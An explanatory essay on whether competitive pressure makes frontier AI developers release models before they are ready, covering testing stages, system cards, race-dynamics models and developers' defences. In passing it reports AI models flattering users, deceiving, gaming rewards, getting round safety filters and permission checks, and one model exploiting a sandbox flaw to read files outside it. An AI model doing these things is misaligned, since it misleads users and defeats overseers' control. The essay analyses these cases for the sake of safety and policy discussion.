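# Release pressure and the readiness of frontier AI models: whether developers ship too early, and what evaluation results can show

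## What it means for an AI model to be ready for release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. In 2026, new frontier models have come out every few weeks. Most beat the models they replace on most tasks, but some also do worse in ways that users or testers notice, and people disagree about why. For example, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that in September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

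In the narrow sense, a model is ready when it meets the standard its developer has set for release. Critics often have a stricter standard in mind, and some of the disagreement comes from people using "ready" for both.

### From pretraining to launch

Building a frontier model starts with pretraining, a long and expensive run in which the model learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of it. A pretrained model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so the developer then uses post-training to shape how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training and the stages after it in detail. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

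OpenAI begins post-training by giving the model examples of ideal answers to copy. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Teams often test many small changes separately and then merge them into one candidate. A team short of time can test too few combinations of changes and miss how they interact. Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

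During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and later chooses one for release. One checkpoint may write better code while another follows instructions more closely. Testing each one fully takes time and computing power, so a hurried team can compare fewer of them, or test an early checkpoint and ship a later one. In the second case, the tests miss any habit the model picked up in between. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise, which avoids this problem.

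The developer then tests the model. OpenAI's tests in 2025 included fixed question sets in areas such as mathematics and coding, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users. Some tests are release gates, which a model must pass before the company may release it, while others only track progress. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's gates mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mostly tracked progress. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, so no sycophancy score could have stopped the launch. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

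A developer can save time here by testing fewer behaviours or by asking fewer questions about each. Small tests hide moderate losses. If a model's score falls from 80 right answers to 71 on a hundred questions, the drop can easily be chance; the same drop on a thousand questions, from 800 to 710, almost certainly is not. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the company described one drop, on hateful requests that combine text and images, as not statistically significant, which leaves open whether the model got slightly worse. There is also less time to find mistakes in the tests themselves. OpenAI published that card on September 3 and on September 22 corrected the scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. (Mistakes like this happen on relaxed schedules too.)

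Many developers also let their own staff use a model before the public gets it. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before any internal use. It then restricted that use for an initial period. The value of such a pilot depends heavily on its length. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. If a behaviour occurs on average once in 10,000 completions, a pilot of 1,000 completions has roughly a 10% chance of including at least one case, and it takes about 30,000 completions to raise that chance to 95%.

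Outside testers look for problems the developer's staff did not think of. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also gave external evaluators several versions of the model, and their findings fed into the launch decision. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for the test, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and disclosed it. Customers can also test a model before release. Anthropic said at the launch of the earlier Fable 5 that some customers with early access had run their own tests on it. A developer under pressure can cut the days of access or bring testers in too late for their findings to change anything, although California and the European Union impose some legal duties to assess risks.

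The developer then publishes a system card, a document that reports its safety tests and the model's known faults. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but cards can be much shorter. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, refers readers to two earlier cards for most of the company's approach to safety. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. A short card doesn't necessarily mean little testing, and the Terra addendum still has chapters on hallucinations, alignment and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help). But the public cannot see what a developer leaves out of the card.

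The last step is the rollout, which many developers do in stages. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI planned to keep testing the earlier GPT-5.6 models during a limited preview. If the stages are too close together, faults that take days of ordinary use to appear reach everybody. OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began a full rollback.

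### Two kinds of unreadiness

A model can be unready because it works badly as a product. It may flatter users, invent facts or leave code half written. Users notice these faults quickly, and the developer can often restore the previous version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours with GPT-4o.

A model can also be unready because nobody has properly tested its dangers, such as how much it would help someone break into computer systems or make a weapon. Users may be delighted with such a model. The problem becomes visible only if someone uses the model to do harm or it does harm on its own, and restoring the old version does not undo that harm.

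Product quality and safety can be entirely separate problems. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release to strengthen and test its safeguards. It had concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was more capable than its predecessor, so product quality was not the reason for the delay. The GPT-4o update was closer to the opposite case, a model that looked good in OpenAI's tests but behaved badly in conversation. The two problems can also overlap, since a model that encourages a distressed person's impulses is both a bad product and a danger.

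Safeguards can also make a product worse. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and accepted that its filters would keep blocking some harmless requests. A customer whose harmless request is blocked may well think the product is unfinished, even though the block results from the developer's caution.

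### Regressions, trade-offs, side effects and rushed releases

Suppose an invented developer, Larch, replaces its model Larch 3 with Larch 4.

A *regression* is a measured loss on a task or behaviour compared with the model being replaced. For example, Larch 3 solved 800 of 1,000 bookkeeping problems, and Larch 4 solved 710 of the same problems with the same harness (the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, time limits and scoring). Whether a result counts as a loss can depend on which model is used for comparison. On Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, the earlier model in its line.

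A *deliberate trade-off* is a loss the developer knew about and accepted in return for a gain elsewhere, including a lower price or faster answers. Larch saw the bookkeeping scores before launch and released Larch 4 anyway because it costs customers a third as much per task. Reaching the market sooner does not count as a gain. If it did, every rushed release would be a deliberate trade-off and the distinction would be useless.

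An *unnoticed side effect* is a loss the developer did not know about because no test covered it, whether or not the schedule was tight. Larch trained its model to give shorter answers, and Larch 4 now leaves out warnings about dangerous combinations of medicines, an omission nobody at Larch had thought to test for.

A release is *rushed* when outside pressure leads a developer to ship earlier than its own standard or plan called for. Larch's plan required four weeks of outside testing, but Larch shipped after two weeks because a rival had launched a model. A release can be rushed without any regression.

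Real cases are harder to classify. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing sycophancy test as a sign that OpenAI released the GPT-4o update prematurely. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company launched because the numbers and the trial users' reactions were good. That account describes an unnoticed side effect and a poor decision about how much weight to give the testers' doubts, but it does not settle whether the company was also in a hurry.

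### What a charge of rushing has to show

Release pressure is any outside reason to ship by a certain date. Rival launches are the most obvious source. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the model surpassed Anthropic's best, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative. OpenAI released two more models that same month, a pace that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called "breakneck". Developers' leads over one another are also small. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models of the top four developers were within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on Arena, where people vote on models' answers, down from about 97 a year before. By the usual formula for such ratings, the leader would win only about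 53% of votes against the model in fourth place. Customers also switch quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported data from the web-hosting company Vercel that put the half-life of a model at six weeks. Investors want to see progress, especially before a company goes public, and a developer event fixes a date months before anyone knows whether the model will be finished.

None of this shows that a particular model came out too early. To accuse a developer of rushing, in the sense that matters to users, is to make three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

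- Pressure fixed the date. Evidence for this would be a schedule that moved after a rival's announcement, internal messages, or the testimony of staff.
- The developer cut work as a result. Here one would look for tests that it planned and never ran, or for testers who got less time than before.
- The released model is worse for it. This takes a link between a particular fault and the work that the developer cut. A comparison with the previous model is not enough, because a model can fall behind its predecessor after unhurried work, and can beat its predecessor while being worse than another month would have made it.

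Pressure can change a model's release date without changing the model. Suppose Larch plans to release Larch 4 on March 20. Its staff choose the final checkpoint and finish every test by March 1, and they plan to spend the remaining time on a launch film and a new website. A rival then announces a launch for March 6, and Larch moves its own to March 5. This is a rushed release by the definition above, because Larch released the model earlier than planned in response to a rival. The website is worse than it would have been on March 20, but customers get the same model.

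Suppose Larch had also skipped a final week of testing for dangerous abilities, and that the tests would have found nothing. The model would be no worse, but Larch would still have risked other people's safety without knowing how it would turn out. Skipping such tests is therefore a serious charge against a developer even when no harm follows, whereas a complaint about product quality has little force unless the product got worse.

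Critics argue that competition leads developers to release models before they have finished training and testing them. They blame competition for the faults that users encounter.

Developers answer that the weaknesses are trade-offs they accepted or side effects they did not foresee, and that they hold back models that fail their tests.

Other observers doubt that many of the reported regressions are real. They suspect that a changed harness, chance variation or users' rising expectations can make a new model look worse when it is at least as good as the old one.

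## The case that competition makes developers release too early

Critics of fast releases argue that developers have a lot to lose by waiting. A frontier model is very expensive to train, and it earns the most in the short period before rivals match it. Another week of testing is sure to lose some sales and attention, but it may find nothing. If a rival launches during that week, customers may leave. So a developer that would prefer to wait may still ship because it expects its rivals not to wait. If this is right, models can come out too early even when no developer is careless, and a company that cares about safety faces the same pressure as one that doesn't.

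### Insiders and commentators

Some of the bluntest versions of this argument come from people who have left the companies. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a note quoted by Revkin (2026) in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Earlier resignations had come with similar warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, identifies a new development: important employees who had stayed at Anthropic openly agreed that the race could end in disaster.

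Another former Anthropic employee, Zarkesh (2026), argued in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that good intentions can intensify the race. Staff who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it "easier to justify compromising on safety principles" to stay at the frontier. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable.

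Other critics point to financial motives. Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in *Scoop* that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared executives would choose profits over safety. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that release decisions rest with chief executives who have "enormous financial conflicts of interest".

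These people know the companies or have followed them for years, but Coxon and Zarkesh were describing the race as a whole rather than the launch date of a particular model. People who resign in protest are also not a random sample of staff, though those who stay have a financial interest in their employer's success. And the companies were still holding back the models that worried Mills's sources.

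In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews major model releases in detail, saw no sign of recklessness in that launch. But if OpenAI made a habit of monthly releases, he found it "hard to believe they're giving each model the proper safety attention". He worries that each release can look acceptable compared with the last one while the normal amount of care gradually shrinks.

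Many researchers share the general concern. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), lists race dynamics among the factors that make every other AI risk worse, because racing creates pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over five years. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities as the most severe, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the description the experts rated already said that competition makes developers more likely to "release unsafe and error-prone systems". Their ratings therefore show how bad they expect the consequences to be, and are not much evidence about how often competition leads to such releases.

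### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument as a mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's own *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

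A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both start at total safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth almost 1 more than losing, so the team gains about 0.01. The extra 0.01 chance of disaster applies only in the half of cases where it wins, a loss of 0.005, so the cut leaves the team better off. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at *s* = 0.5. The race now ends in disaster half the time, and each team still has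 only a 50% chance of winning. Both would have been better off if they could have agreed to stay safe.

In general, teams without information choose a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), or total safety if that number is above 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to bear the added risk. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%.

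The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities, and public information is most dangerous when the race is close. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6. If each knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half that number. A wins with a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If both capabilities are public, A knows that B can score at most 0.6, by dropping all precautions. A then needs a score of 0.6 to be sure of winning, so it keeps a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. But if B's capability were only 0.2, A could keep a safety level of 0.6 and still be sure of winning, and the risk would be 40%.

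The following table gives the risk of disaster for µ = 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. The percentages follow from the formulas in the paper.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
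| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Lower enmity (*e*) and a higher µ also reduce the risk a lot. A higher µ means that skill matters more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. With two teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk is zero without information, 33% when teams know only their own capability, and 42% when they know everyone's. Adding teams usually raises the risk but can lower it when µ is high and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

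These percentages depend entirely on the assumed values, so they are not forecasts. But the model shows that rational teams can take large risks without misjudging or ignoring the danger, even though the winner would lose everything in a disaster.

Ordinary product launches differ from this race in ways that mostly weaken the pressure. The model has one race with one winner, whereas AI developers launch repeatedly and a company in second place still has customers, which corresponds to a lower *e*. A developer can also withdraw a faulty chatbot. But frontier developers are in a close race and can see a good deal of each other's progress from benchmark scores, which is the dangerous case in the worked example. I would rely on the model only for the direction of the pressure. Later work has concentrated on its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, treats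 competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and sets out to measure it.

### An experiment with paid players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simulated AI race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed data from 338. Many of those excluded had run out of time at some step. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

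Unsafe moves carried a private risk, because a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. The rate was 64% in the group with the 10% maximum and 56% in each of the other two. Even in the group with the 90% maximum, choosing Unsafe could be reasonable, because a single Unsafe move could be enough to win. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who also stayed Safe would tie and earn 59 units. A player who chose Unsafe once would win, run a 10% risk of a setback, and earn about 99 units on average.

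Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players in the 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant in the regressions that adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

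Players' clearest tendency was to copy their rivals. In the main regressions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 65% to 70% of the time. In another analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the pattern may therefore come from pairs that played aggressively throughout.

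The evidence for the "falling behind" in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one of the two fullest regressions, but the effect was slightly smaller and not significant in the other. By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. The researchers found the patterns in rivalry and race position through exploratory analysis after their predictions had failed, so these results need a new test.

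A bigger limit on applying this experiment to AI developers is that every participant had a rival, so it cannot show how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. The participants were also strangers who played for about 20 minutes for a few pounds, and the screen showed them their exact risk. A developer does not know its risk that precisely, many people share its decisions, and its mistakes can hurt outsiders. The experiment makes it more plausible that risk-taking spreads between rivals, but it gives little evidence of how strongly this happens between companies.

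### How a lack of time could cause a regression

Even if competition brings a launch forward, the new model will not necessarily be worse than the old one, so critics also need to explain how losing that time causes faults.

Competition may leave a developer with fewer checkpoints to choose from, because it has less time to test them. Suppose a developer has saved five checkpoints, each with a 30% chance of having no serious regression. If it tests all five, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one without a serious regression. If it tests only two, the chance is 51%. This is an inference from how developers choose models, and the example overstates the effect because checkpoints from the same training run tend to share faults.

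Late reinforcement learning is another possible cause. Suppose Larch 4 scores poorly on coding shortly before launch, so Larch trains it further on coding problems whose answers a program can check. This training changes the same network that produces the model's medical advice and its tone in conversation. If no reward signal covers those behaviours, the training won't correct them when they get worse. With more time, Larch could mix in other tasks, repeat all its tests and adjust again.

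Parts of this argument are documented. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes training changes that looked good on the company's measures but together made the model sycophantic. Mills reported that as models become more capable, they get better at "gaming" their rewards, including by getting around safety guardrails when cheating scores higher. But the link between these problems and a deadline is inferred. A developer with plenty of time can still train on the wrong rewards, and might even introduce a new fault by spending two extra weeks on more reinforcement learning.

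Some tests also take days, and more computers don't always shorten them. A developer can run a thousand short conversations at once, but testing an agent over three days of work takes at least three days. Suppose a long test takes six days, a fix takes four, and repeating the test takes another six. A developer with ten days left before launch can find the fault and attempt a fix, but has no time to repeat the test. It has to delay the launch, drop the change or ship without knowing whether the fix worked. This argument too is based on reasoning about schedules, not on evidence from a particular launch.

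Delaying a release helps only if developers use the time for checks that could reveal the model's problems. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so another week of its existing tests might have missed it. A longer trial with users might have revealed it.

Finally, a developer can ship with a fault it knows about and leave the repair for the next version. Shipping with known faults is documented. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, for example, it disclosed that the model's Instant version refused fewer requests for sexualised text than its predecessor. The disclosure alone doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to change this or lacked the time to do so. Frequent releases make it easier to postpone repairs, since the next version is only weeks away, but they also mean users live with each fault for less time.

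### Whether competition also rewards waiting

The main objection to the critics' argument is that a bad release is expensive. If customers can switch to a new model within weeks, they can leave a faulty one just as quickly. Business customers remember failures, journalists report them, and a rival that waited can advertise a more reliable product. A developer that plans beyond the next month therefore has a commercial reason to finish its work before release.

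This objection is strong for faults that users notice, such as flattery or broken code, but much weaker for missing safety tests. Customers cannot punish a developer for a danger that neither they nor the developer has found, and if the skipped tests would have found nothing, the developer gains time without harming its reputation. Even visible faults may do the developer little harm if it can fix them quickly. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, while a rival's head start can last for weeks.

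The setback in Fernández Domingos and Han's game works somewhat like a loss of reputation, because it falls only on a player who took the risk and won. Raising its maximum probability from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference to how often people chose Unsafe. In the researchers' simulations of competing strategies, however, a high enough private risk favoured players who started Safe and then copied their rival. People may therefore not respond to the risk as a calculation would predict, even when it makes caution the better strategy.

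A serious accident could also hurt the whole industry. John Thornhill warned in The Straits Times that a disaster could bring a furious public backlash and excessive regulation (*Going faster will only slow AI down*, 2026). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that racing to artificial general intelligence is not in the racers' own interest, because it adds to the risks they face, its rewards may be smaller than they look, and it makes opponents more likely to race.

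*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when a shared danger would restrain two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can race, pause or move at any speed in between, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if this risk is low, but if it is high, the leading firm holds back until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

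The risk of disaster may have to be large before two firms earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing. Suppose that racing together would make each firm's profits grow by 20% a year, and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, keeping pace is then more profitable only if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 10% a year. A flattering chatbot poses far less risk than that, because it does not end the industry's profits and may even send customers to the rival. For faults of this kind, restraint has to come from the developer's concern for its own reputation.

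Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest because the teams in their model choose their precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting their speed, so a firm that can see its rival holding back has less to fear from doing the same.

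## The case that the weaknesses are chosen, and that developers do wait

Developers acknowledge that they compete. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

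The developers' defence starts with the critics' next claim, that competition leads to unfinished models. A new model can be worse at something even though its developer finished all the planned work.

### Why a finished model can still be worse

Every model is a compromise among skill, honesty, caution, price and speed, and improving one often worsens another. Suppose Larch 3 reliably answers 700 of 1,000 factual questions and guesses at the other 300, getting 60 of them right. It scores 760 and makes 240 false statements. Larch then trains Larch 4, which has the same knowledge, to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Larch 4 scores 700 and makes no false statements. It does worse on a test that counts only right answers, although most users would probably prefer it.

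Stronger safeguards can also make a model less useful. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks. On jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added a monitor that can stop the model if its reasoning or actions look unauthorised. The company warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may have to review an action before the task continues, but when a business runs Astra through its own software, the task stops. OpenAI disclosed all this before launch, so the trade-off was deliberate.

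Monitoring also uses computing power that could otherwise go into better models or cheaper answers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's training and tests takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

This defence covers only losses that the developer knew about when it released the model. A warning before launch is good evidence that the developer knew. An explanation given after users complain is much weaker evidence, because a developer can call almost any loss a trade-off in hindsight.

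### Short gaps and long development

Developers work on several models at once, so the short gaps between launches that critics often point to don't show how long each model took. Suppose a developer spends 36 weeks on each model and starts a new one every six weeks. Once the first is finished, it will launch a model every six weeks.

OpenAI works on successive models in parallel. While it was preparing Astra for release in August 2026, it already had large reinforcement-learning runs planned for future versions, and it restarted one on August 28, six days before publishing Astra's system card. Development can also draw on older research. Claw Times, relaying a report in India Today, said Brockman had described a model code-named Spud as the product of two years of research. So when a developer denies rushing a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2, a short gap since its last launch doesn't refute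 the denial.

But the final tests can still be rushed when development is long. If one team at Larch runs those tests on every model, it has only six weeks for each, however long the earlier stages took. Larch also has less chance to learn from its users, because when they first find a fault in a new model, the next five are already under way and may share it.

### When a developer should stop working on a model

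Even a developer with no rivals must eventually stop improving a model. To maximise profit, it should release the model when the expected gain from another week of work falls below the cost of a week's delay. The gain comes from extra sales, fewer repairs and less reputational damage. The cost is mostly lost sales, including sales to customers who leave in the meantime.

Suppose Larch 4 is good enough to sell, but another week of work would add $32 million to its value. Each further week would add half as much as the one before, because Larch fixes the most important faults first. Suppose also that the work benefits outsiders as much as it benefits Larch, for example by preventing criminals from using the model to defraud people. The last column of the table adds this benefit to Larch's own.

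| Extra week of work | Gain to Larch | Gain to Larch and outsiders together |
|---|---|---|
| First | $32 million | $64 million |
| Second | $16 million | $32 million |
| Third | $8 million | $16 million |
| Fourth | $4 million | $8 million |
| Fifth | $2 million | $4 million |
| Sixth | $1 million | $2 million |

If a week's delay costs Larch $6 million, it should work for three more weeks. The third week would add $8 million, but the fourth would add only $4 million. Three weeks of work would bring in $56 million and cost $18 million, for a profit of $38 million. Stopping a week earlier or later would give $36 million.

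Larch 4 would still have faults at launch, and fixing them would be worth almost $8 million to the company. The best point in the developers' favour is probably that users can nearly always find something another week would have fixed, even in a model that nobody hurried.

Now suppose a rival launches a strong model and Larch's customers start to leave, so that each week of delay costs Larch $12 million. The third week is no longer worth it, and Larch should ship after two. Fixing the remaining faults would be worth almost $16 million, twice as much as before.

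A rival's launch doesn't always make the best release date earlier. If the cost of delay rose only to $7 million, Larch should still work on the model for three weeks. The launch could also make further work more valuable, because customers will compare Larch 4 with the rival's model and ignore Larch 4 if it is clearly worse.

Shipping after two weeks instead of the planned three would still be rushing, even though it is Larch's most profitable choice. A developer therefore can't answer the charge of rushing just by showing that its decision made commercial sense.

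The most profitable date can also be too early for the public. Delay usually costs the public less than it costs Larch, since a customer who switches to a rival still gets a model. Suppose it costs the public $3 million a week. Larch should then work for five weeks if benefits to outsiders are counted, but it would choose three weeks without the rival and two with it. The rival's launch makes waiting more expensive for Larch but may make it cheaper for the public, because users now have another good model.

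(This can also go the other way. If a model would help hospitals or let software companies repair dangerous security flaws, users may gain far more than they pay, and the developer's best date can be too late for the public.)

The rule works poorly for catastrophic risks. The value of another week of safety testing depends on a small chance of a huge loss, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence. A release gate avoids this problem because the model has to pass it, however long that delays release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. A developer with such gates can release on the most profitable date after the model passes. Competition would then shorten the work on quality but not the required safety work, as long as the developer doesn't weaken its gates.

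Developers do sometimes weaken their safety commitments. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In its new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This may be right, but the new policy makes Anthropic's willingness to wait depend partly on what its rivals do.

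### Releasing early to a few people

Developers can also argue for releasing a model before they have found all its faults, because some faults appear only in use. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* takes its title from a statement of principles that Altman published in 2026. The faulty GPT-4o update fits the argument well, since it passed OpenAI's tests and users noticed its flattery within days.

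A fault too rare to appear in a small pilot can show up quickly in wider use. If it occurs once in 100,000 conversations and Larch gives the model to 10,000 people who each have ten conversations a day, the fault will occur about once a day. Those people will also bring documents, languages and habits that Larch's testers never thought of. Limiting the release to 10,000 people keeps the damage small while Larch looks for the cause.

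A limited release can also give other people time to prepare. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It planned to extend access to more defenders, who could use those abilities to find and fix security flaws.

The argument depends on who gets the model first. A trial among security professionals will reveal little about how the model treats a distressed teenager. Users also have to recognise the fault, which is harder with flattery because many people enjoy it. The developer also has to allow enough time between stages, and between models, to act on what it learns. Altman acknowledged a version of this problem in remarks quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), saying OpenAI might have to pace development so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities.

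### Whether a model should face the public before it helps build its successor

Developers increasingly use their own models to build better ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei has proposed slowing this process with a waiting period, perhaps 60 days, before a new model may help train its successor. In December 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supported the proposal but argued that the 60 days should start only when the developer releases the model publicly.

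AdamYedidia (2026) summarises the reasoning in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. Public release is risky because users may get around the safeguards and do harm, but letting a model help build a more powerful one is riskier. A developer should therefore release a model before using it to help build the next one, and if it isn't confident enough to release the model, it certainly shouldn't use it for that.

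Patel expects commercial incentives to push developers toward holding models back. As models begin to replace workers, each release may provoke the public and governments, a reaction developers can avoid by improving their models in private. Developers may also come to care less about serving customers than about reaching superintelligence first. He cites estimates from a leaked investor letter that about a third of all Claude use is Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. If he is right, developers could eventually keep their best models to themselves for too long, the opposite of what critics worry about.

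Patel's argument is weakened by the fact that the two risks are partly different. A model may be unsafe to release because criminals could use it to plan attacks, yet pose little danger when only the developer's own staff use it. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using a model and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself, and only the second danger clearly applies to internal work. AdamYedidia, who found Patel's essay very convincing overall, doubted that a trouble-free public release would be strong evidence that a model could safely help build its successor. Customers mostly ask for other kinds of work, so they might never see how the model behaves when it can change another model's training.

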